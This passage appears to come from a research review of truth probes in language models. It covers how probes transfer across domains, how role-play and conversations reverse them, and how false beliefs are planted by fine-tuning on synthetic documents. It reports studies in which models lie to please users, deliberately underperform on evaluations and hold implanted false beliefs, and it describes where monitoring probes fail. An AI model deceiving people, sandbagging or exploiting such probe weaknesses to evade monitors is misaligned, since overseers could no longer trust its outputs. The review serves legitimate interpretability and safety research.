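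Boppana and colleagues used their better probes to predict the model's final answer at different points in its reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could often predict it almost from the start, long before it appeared in the text. On harder science questions, the predictions improved only gradually. In one case, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python code. The probe was up to 90% confident in the answer that is correct for Python 2, until R1's reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3. Both the text and the probe's prediction then changed. So when a statement takes several steps to judge, readings taken before and after the reasoning can differ without either being a mistake.

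A label for the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) could label every step because they trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back when stuck, so a program can check at each point whether the target is still reachable. Probes on the model's activations could detect whether it was. They could also predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end.

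Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along these directions, along differences of averages, and along directions optimized to make correct answers more likely. None of these directions consistently improved the model's reasoning. The model may not use the information that the probes detect. Steering may also be too crude for this task, since a push towards "correct" doesn't specify which two numbers to combine next.

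## Facts, logic, fiction and ethics: one truth direction or many

"Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story, "99 < 100" is true in arithmetic, and most people would accept that lying to a jury is wrong. If a model represents the truth of all three statements along one direction, a single probe could check almost anything the model writes. If it uses a separate direction for each, researchers need new labels for every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of statements within one subject, whereas the studies below vary the subject, the task or the kind of truth.

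### Training on forty datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets and tested on the same eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from the training data: answering short questions, summarizing, and choosing how a story or sentence ends. Average accuracy rose to 70% on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and 77% on Mistral-7B. Asking the LLaMA model whether each answer was correct was 65% accurate. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

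Many of these datasets came without wrong answers, and the researchers mostly had GPT-4 write them, so a probe could succeed by recognizing GPT-4's style. A probe whose training data included the summary datasets scored 96% on one of them, far higher than on any of the question datasets, which looks more like recognizing a style than checking facts. The datasets of endings come with their own wrong options, and the probe trained on other tasks still averaged 68% on them. So style doesn't explain all of the improvement, although a bad ending to a story is implausible rather than false.

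Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether the answers were right. The probes transferred among general-knowledge questions but mostly not to biology or school mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself, and replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small networks didn't help.

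Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since random directions would have a similarity close to 0. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for three benchmarks on five models, mostly below 0.17. The labels also make it hard to draw conclusions about truth, because they record whether the model answered correctly. That depends on how hard the question is, and what makes a biology question hard has little to do with what makes a sum hard. Probes that detect difficulty could therefore fail to transfer even if the model had a single truth direction.

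### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right. On their hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that work in only one, and others that work in several. They tested it on these sets:

| Set | Example or set-up | What counts as false or dishonest |
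|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles." | The same with four sides and angles |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes." | The same with 24 pairs |
| Logical | "99 < 100." | "99 < 90." |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly." | "Peter Pan cannot fly." |
| Ethical | A user describes an action and the model judges whether it is wrong | A judgment that most people would reject |
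| Agreeing with a user | An expert user gives an answer to an exam question | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
| Dishonest speaker | A user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest | A true statement |

The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the true ones and then altered them to make the false ones. The 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing collection of everyday moral judgments.

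For the agreement set, the researchers asked the model science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert, such as a physics professor, who gives a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, as Llama-3.3-70B did in 8.5% of cases, they counted its reply as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert gives the model's original answer.

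The probes read the average activation over all the tokens of a reply, at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own set. The probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. Another probe was trained on all the sets together, including three older tests in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately does badly on an evaluation, or lies while playing a role. It did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on a single set.

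Transfer among the five kinds of statement is weaker evidence for a single truth direction than it seems. In four of the sets, each false statement is an altered version of a well-known true one, sometimes made by adding "not". The true statements are therefore usually more familiar, and "not" appears mostly in false ones, so a probe could use the same cues in all four sets. The ethical examples aren't built this way, so transfer to and from them is more informative.

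The five sets also don't have factual truth in common. Peter Pan doesn't exist, so a probe for literal truth should fail on the fictional set, unless the model reads "Peter Pan can fly" as "In the story, Peter Pan can fly", as people do. The ethical labels record what people generally consider wrong, and philosophers dispute whether moral judgments can be true or false. In all five sets, an informed person would accept the "true" statements. This shared property is close to the "commonly believed" confound that Marks and Tegmark could not rule out, and these sets can't rule it out either.

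### Are the lies lies?

In the dishonest-speaker set, true statements count as lies because the user asked for false ones. A probe that detected factual truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 here, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a truth probe is defective. But 0.55 is also far from 0, which suggests that the instruction affected what the probes were detecting. Probes trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, because they had learned from their labels to score false statements higher.

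The agreement set has a different problem, because the model's belief may have changed. A student who defers to a professor isn't lying, and the model switched answers more often when it was less confident in its first one. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only answers with a probability above 0.5, but deferring to an expert is still reasonable when the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6.

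In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register a user's error even when they agree with it. In the experiment, users gave an answer to a trivia question and asked whether they were correct. Pandey looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In all twelve models, the heads that differed most between right and wrong users overlapped heavily with those that differed most between true and false statements. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy on plain facts. Probes trained on the users' claims also transferred to plain statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models but 0.61 on a fourth.

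Pandey says the transfer is better because a difference of averages captures what the tasks share, while ordinary probes pick up details of one task. But the paper's appendix describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regression. A more likely reason is that Pandey reads the activation at the end of the user's message and labels whether the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues read the model's reply and label whether the model is lying. A model could represent a user's mistake like any other false statement and still represent its own agreement with it differently. Pandey's transfer scores also cover all wrong users, including those the model corrects, so they don't show that the model represents the mistake as false when it agrees with the user.

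### What chat training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models by training probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets and testing them on the agreement set. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 for the 70B chat version and 0.59 for the 8B chat version. On two Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights.

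Chat training seems to change the representation of plain factual truth much less. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a truth direction computed on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B also worked on the chat version. On each of six factual datasets, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a direction computed on the chat version. The two results are compatible if chat training mostly changes how the model represents agreeing with a user.

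Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models agree with users too readily. Pandey's results give some reason for doubt, because training two models to contradict wrong users cut their rates of agreement from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, but changed the transfer between the agreement and factual probes only slightly, by at most 0.026.

### Why failed transfer doesn't settle the dispute

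Ying and colleagues argue that two probes can each fail on the other's data even when a single direction works for both datasets, and that training on both can reveal that direction. Suppose true statements of fact have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), while honest replies to a user have (1, −1) and dishonest ones (−1, 1). A probe trained on the facts learns the direction (1, 1), which gives every reply a score of 0, so its AUROC on replies is 0.5. A probe trained on the replies fails on the facts in the same way. Yet the direction (1, 0) separates both sets perfectly.

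*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which a model should tell a secret number, 0 or 1, to allies and the opposite number to rivals. One version of Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but one trained on both kinds scored 1. The prompt states the number, so the second probe may only be reading a copy of it, but the information was clearly still there when the first probe failed.

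But the arithmetic also supports the opposite view. The direction (1, 0) is half the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. So we can describe the same four points as having one shared truth direction plus a second feature, or as having two unrelated directions that a probe can add together. We can't tell from classification scores on these points which description is right. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their seven separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. They took this as evidence that the directions were separate.

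### A better measure of similarity

Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, even if the activations barely vary along it. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

weighted cosine = (w_A·Σw_B) ÷ √[(w_A·Σw_A) × (w_B·Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, because nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first number. The two probes would therefore almost always agree.

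Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each set, tested it on the others, and compared its direction with that of the probe trained on the test set. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. They found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine mostly compares dimensions that hardly affect the scores. This undermines the low cosines in Azizian and colleagues' study and in *Correctness Is a Direction* as evidence of separate truth directions, but not the drops in performance, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

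The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it will usually do well too. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on the target set, and therefore labels for that set, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

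### Removing directions one at a time

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets together, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Erasing a direction v of length 1 replaces each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v for the next probe to use.

The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The next few directions also worked across the sets, although each was perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy alone doesn't identify any one of them as the model's notion of truth, as was also the case with the 20 perpendicular probes in the replication of contrast-consistent search.

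After erasing the directions shared by all or several sets, the researchers trained probes on each set separately. These probes still worked on their own set but were close to chance on most others. In another experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to tell true from false in one kind of statement. Probes then trained on a second kind still did well on that kind and transferred to some others, but failed on the rest. This is expected if some directions are shared by only a few kinds of truth.

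These experiments show that probes can find both general and specific directions. It is less clear that every specific direction represents a kind of truth. Once the shared directions are removed, a probe will use whatever still separates the two groups, which could include peculiarities of how Gemini altered the statements.

### A direction that doesn't improve answers

Steering offers a way to check whether a direction matters to the model. Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

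log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised the difference between the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. Most of the specific directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

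The general direction may be the model's own notion of truth but play no part in recalling answers. The steering here tested recall rather than judgment, as did Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's unfinished statements. This reading fits the steering results of Du and colleagues, who computed a direction from five factual datasets and used it to change how Llama-3.1-8B labelled statements from a sixth. The effects on the base model were between 0.61 and 0.83, where 1 means a complete switch to the opposite label. But all six datasets contain plain facts, and the researchers computed the direction at the point where the model was about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the choice of word.

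The general direction may instead be a composite that the researchers created by training on many datasets at once. Steering with it would then steer along all its component directions, including the sycophancy direction, which did even more harm on its own than the general one. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility and suggest that such directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

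The labels make the second reading more plausible for the probe trained on everything. That probe has to score true statements above false ones in ordinary replies but below them when the user has asked for a dishonest speaker, and no notion of factual truth gives both orderings. "What the user asked for" would fit both cases, but it doesn't separate the examples in the agreement set, where the model gives the user's answer whether or not the reply counts as a lie. This argument doesn't apply to the steering result, because Ying and colleagues computed that direction without the dishonest-speaker set.

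The two readings differ most on kinds of statement missing from the training data. A shared notion of truth should extend to them, but a composite need not. Liu and colleagues' 70% on new tasks suggests that something does extend, while Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that much does not. For lying, the evidence favours a composite, since probes trained on five kinds of truth barely beat chance on either lying set. Adding those sets to the training data fixed the problem, but that required examples of both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that a probe trained on every known kind of deception could still miss a new one.

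## Whose belief is read: context, conversation and role-play

Suppose a language model is playing Charles Darwin, and a probe gives a high score to "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", a false statement that physicists of Darwin's day believed. The probe might be detecting that the statement fits the conversation, that Darwin would have said it, or that the model itself takes it to be true. For a sentence presented without context, such as one about Paris, all three usually agree, so experiments on such sentences can't show which one the probe detects.

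### Premises that support or contradict a statement

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put a premise before the statement to judge. In one dataset, the prompt says the model is looking at a picture and gives a description of it, such as "Four children are playing in some water." The prompt also labels the description correct or incorrect. The statement to judge is "The children are wet." The other dataset uses school science questions, with premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere." The researchers also tried unrelated premises, strings of random letters and no premise at all. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions.

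They divided each error by the effect of the affirmed premise. For example, if a probe gives a statement 0.5 on its own and 0.9 after a supporting premise, the premise's effect is 0.4. If random letters raise the score from 0.5 to 0.7, the relative error is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

A model can reasonably respond in two ways to a premise that the text calls incorrect. It can trust the text and treat the premise as false, so that the premise no longer supports the statement, or it can rely on its own view of the premise and ignore the word "incorrect". If the probe gives 0.6 after the negated premise, the error is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.25 if the model should trust the text and (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75 if it should rely on its own view. If the premise has any effect, the two errors can't both be zero.

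The table shows results for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, trained on statements with affirmed premises.

| | School science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, supporting premise called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Average score, supporting premise called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Average score, contradicting premise called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Average score, contradicting premise called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |
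| Error, random letters | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Error, unrelated premise | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Error if the model should trust the text | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Error if the model should use its own view | 1.16 | 0.28 |

These probes were at least 94% accurate, but irrelevant premises moved their scores more than half as much as relevant ones did. For probes trained without premises, random letters often had about as much effect as a real premise. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

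The model can't have its own view of the premise about pictures, because there is no picture, even though the low error in the last row suggests that it relies on such a view. The probe may be responding to the association between water and wetness, whether the text affirms or denies the description. The model does have knowledge of school science, but the word "incorrect" made a large difference there.

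A belief probe should respond to relevant context. If the text says that four children are playing in water, the probe should show more confidence that they are wet. Random letters should not change its output, because they give no evidence either way. It's harder to say what should happen when the text contradicts something the model knows. A person who reads that New York is not in the northern hemisphere can work out what would follow without believing it. A probe that follows the text in such a case is detecting the consequences of an assumption rather than the model's beliefs.

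In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the probes' scores depended more on whether the text affirmed a premise if the model had been trained to follow instructions. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. This tendency is useful when a model has to work from a user's documents, but it makes the probe's score a less reliable guide to what the model would represent as true without them.

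They also steered Llama-2-13B by moving the activations of affirmed premises towards "false". Scores fell for statements that the premises supported and rose for statements that they contradicted. If the shift had carried over from the premise to the statement, both sets of scores would have fallen, so the direction seems to play some part in the inference. The largest change was only about ten percentage points.

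### Instructions to answer falsely

An instruction to lie should change a model's answer without changing its belief. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to label statements "True" or "False" as an honest assistant, as an assistant with no stated character, or as a dishonest assistant that must answer incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the dishonest instruction cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B's answers remained 92% accurate, so it mostly failed to follow the instruction.

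Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. At the best layers, the probes were 80% to 87% accurate under all three instructions. The researchers conclude that the factual signal survives and that the model reverses its answer in later layers. But when the correct response to an instruction is always the reverse of the truth, a probe that predicts the response also predicts whether the statement is true. It can't show whether the model still represents a true statement as true or has only prepared to write "False".

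They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama, the average features under the dishonest instruction differed most from those under the honest one at around layers 10 to 16. The honest and neutral averages stayed close together. These averages can't show whether the representation of truth has flipped. On a balanced dataset, a feature that is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones averages 0.5, and still does if the values are swapped. The averages do reflect anything that all the dishonest prompts share, such as the word "dishonest".

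A better test is to train a probe on ordinary answers and apply it, unchanged, to reversed ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones, so it had probably learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was true.

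Lampinen and colleagues next added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual truth, to the probe's training data to find a direction that would stay the same when the required answer changed. They used this more robust probe in the rest of their experiments.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

The sturdier probe still reversed in some conversations. In one, written by another model and replayed to Gemma, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers about chakras above right ones, while its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

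A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, although the "factual" answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" are disputed. The effect was much the same when Gemma wrote its own side of that conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge has not changed. They replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagree about whether they are conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Openly fictional stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the scores partway back.

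The swings make a lasting change of belief unlikely. But they would also occur if the model had no views of its own on these questions and only expressed those of whichever speaker's lines it was writing. Either way, a monitoring system that used a probe trained on short prompts would have misclassified the claims about chakras as factual.

A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. In another test, steering Gemma along one direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer "No". On the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

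### People of another era

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found much smaller changes in a truth probe's output when models played people from the past. The 15 characters included Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each one, a language model wrote 120 claims that the person would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. All 240 are false today, so if the probe starts to classify only the accepted claims as true, the role has probably affected its output.

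The researchers induced the roles in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, or gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers that didn't name the person. They also trained models on 300 answers written in character, or gave them a more thorough "character training" based on a description of the person's worldview and the model's own reflections in character. For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

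Given the system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B always identified itself as the character, but the truth probe's scores hardly moved towards "true". The table shows results for the methods that changed the model's weights. A probe score of 0 is the average for false statements, and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert a false claim. They then either objected that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

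| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on 300 answers mostly changed how the model spoke. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Character training made it far more committed to the claims and led it to deny modern facts that the person would have rejected.

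The shifts in the table aren't fully comparable. The figure for bad medical advice comes from different statements, mainly denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. The 0.12 for character training is how much more accepted claims rose than rejected ones at layer 30, where a separate check found that the original probe could not separate true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, where it could, this difference was 0.20 for character training and −0.03 for the 300 answers. The contrast between those two methods is therefore better supported than the comparison with bad medical advice.

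The probe reversed in the chakra conversation but barely moved for Darwin, and the reason isn't clear. Where the statements appeared doesn't seem to explain much of the difference. The role-play study usually put them in the user's message, where the character isn't asserting them, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. Moving the statements to the model's side of the conversation did not change the role-play results much. A more likely reason is that Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on answers in chat format, and such a probe may depend more on what the speaker would say than one trained on plain statements. The chakra conversation also showed the model making the strange claims at length, whereas the system prompt only described the character.

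The role-play researchers warn that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. The system-prompt result is some evidence against the likelihood explanation. Claims about the aether become much more likely when the model speaks as Darwin, so a probe that measured only likelihood should have scored them much higher. But likelihood could explain a smaller effect, in which the system prompt lowered the scores of false claims in general but lowered those of accepted claims less.

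The behavioural tests don't settle this either. Models trained on the 300 answers defended claims with low probe scores about 7% of the time and claims with high scores about 27% of the time. So the probe scores are related to the models' behaviour, but a model might also be more likely to defend claims that just sound plausible.

### After the user pushes back

A user can change a model's answer without giving it a role. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models short trivia questions and trained a probe to predict which of their first answers were right. Tran then added another user message and kept the probe fixed. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions. "Likelihood" is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, and "self-rating" is the probability that it calls the answer true when asked.

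| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees with the answer | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The model's stated confidence fell even when the user agreed with it, and when a user's correction raised accuracy to 84.5%. The probe's score rose in both cases. It rose most, by 0.64, when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell by 0.35 when a user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer. But it also rose by 0.38 when the user asked again and the model stayed wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

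The probe could still be measuring belief, since the model may believe its wrong answer. But the score rose when the user merely asked again, which is a problem because asking again gives the model no evidence for the answer.

Part of the rise was probably an artefact, because the probe was trained on the same first answers. It gave the wrong ones very low scores, which almost any change in the activations could raise. On questions left out of training, scores still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. For the other four models, the change was close to zero or negative when the user asked again.

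The self-rating gave different results. When a user persuaded Qwen2.5-7B to replace a right answer with a wrong one, its self-rating fell by 0.85. The model gave the user's answer but didn't rate it as true, which looks more like giving in than changing its mind, as in the experiments on lying to please a user. After such messages, the self-rating still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86, while the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.65.

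### Probing for the speaker

A probe's score can depend on which character the model is speaking as, so it may help to measure the character directly. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, applied principal component analysis and kept the top three directions. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, with the ordinary assistant close to the honest group. They did the same for characters who flatter people and characters who criticise them.

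They then trained probes to detect deception or flattery using only an activation's positions along the three directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes that used the whole activation, though some did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. The gains were largest where the whole-activation probes had transferred poorly. Mahadik and Skapars found broadly similar results on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did not test larger models or other families.

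Directions that describe the speaker may therefore help to detect dishonest behaviour in unfamiliar settings. They don't show whether a particular statement is true or whether the model believes it. An honest speaker can be wrong, as a Victorian might be about the aether, and a dishonest speaker can mislead people using only true statements.

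## Models whose beliefs were put there by training

When a truth probe gives a high score to a claim about chakras or the aether, researchers can't tell whether the score is correct, because they have no independent way to check whether the model believes the claim. Some have tried to solve this by training a belief into a model and checking whether their measurements detect it. This test works only if the training instilled the belief, and confirming that also requires measuring what the model believes.

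### Teaching a model something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama-3.3-70B false facts, one at a time, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to write 40,000 documents that fit the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in its original training. Each invented document began with the same tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

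This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers compared it with persuasive system prompts, keeping the best of 20 for each fact, and with AlphaEdit, which makes small changes to a model's weights to replace one answer with another. The 24 false facts fell into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | Nothing that contradicts it |
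| Events before the training data ends | In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf. | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic science that contradicts it |

### Which facts take hold

A model that believes the claim about cakes should use it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A judge model decided whether each response was consistent with the false fact or the true one, and skipped unclear cases. Document training and prompting both made the model use most of the false facts, though it used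 egregious ones less in practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make the model use the false facts.

Of the two successful methods, training on documents held up better than prompting when the models were challenged. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This barely affected the document-trained models, but the prompted model often dropped the false fact. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The document-trained models usually kept defending it and often tried to persuade the other model, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning didn't correct the false answers either. A Qwen model trained in the same way considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and still chose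 450°F.

The implanted beliefs were least robust when they were egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. There may be no single answer to whether this model believes the law.

The success with events after the training data ends is less impressive than it looks, because the model already found many of the false versions plausible before it was trained on them. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and in their false versions, these events had not happened.

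### What truth probes make of implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to each implanted claim and the fact it replaced. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Document training usually succeeded, except on the most egregious claims.

Prompting succeeded about as widely, but the prompted model abandoned many of the same facts when challenged, which raises doubt about whether the probe measures belief. The probe may have responded to what the prompt asserted, as other probes responded to premises in experiments by Schouten and colleagues. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, system prompts barely changed a truth probe's output, but those prompts described a character, while the prompts here argued for a claim.

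Training a model on thousands of documents saying that cakes should be baked at 450°F may make it believe the claim, but it also makes the claim familiar. A probe that detected only familiarity would pass this test too.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and included 20 other facts in the test without implanting them. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probes could not detect the implanted falsehoods about events after the end of the training data, or three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the others, including those introduced through prompts.

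A probe that detects an implanted falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal a text was. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that difference.

### Negating an implanted claim

*Social Priors* includes a test with negation, which can separate truth from familiarity. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and kinds of people but differed in the people's motives. In one set, most users want to help others, and in another they want to exploit others. The other two describe users who pursue their own legitimate goals and users who just want to finish the task.

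The researchers fitted a general truth direction, as defined by Bürger and colleagues, to the original model and kept it fixed. Training could have changed the activations enough to stop the direction from working, so they tested it in 15 models on 200 new statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, the topics used to fit it. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, so the direction still worked on ordinary facts, but this test did not measure whether it detected the implanted beliefs.

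For models whose beliefs were put there by training, the researchers compared claims from all four sets. In each model's activations, the claims from its own documents lay further towards "true" than the others. The researchers then negated the claims to test whether the direction detects truth or familiarity. Suppose a claim from the model's own documents scores 2 and a claim from another set scores −1. If the direction detects truth, adding "not" might change the scores to −1 and 1, which are changes of −3 and +2. If it detects familiarity, both scores should stay roughly the same. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −5 for truth and about 0 for familiarity, and it cancels any shift that "not" causes equally in all statements. The difference was negative, as expected for truth, in all 12 cases the researchers could test.

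So the direction tracks a claim's meaning, not just how often the model has seen its words. As in the earlier negation tests, it could still be detecting what is widely accepted, especially since the documents present each claim as an established finding.

The models also acted on what they had read. The one trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where it could send a partner up to $10, it sent $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. But its predictions and actions didn't always match. When the partner was an AI user with a record of repaying generously, this model and the one trained on documents about helpful users expected nearly the same return ($14.9 and $15.2), but this model sent only $3.7 while the other sent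 about $8.6.

### Models trained to hide a belief

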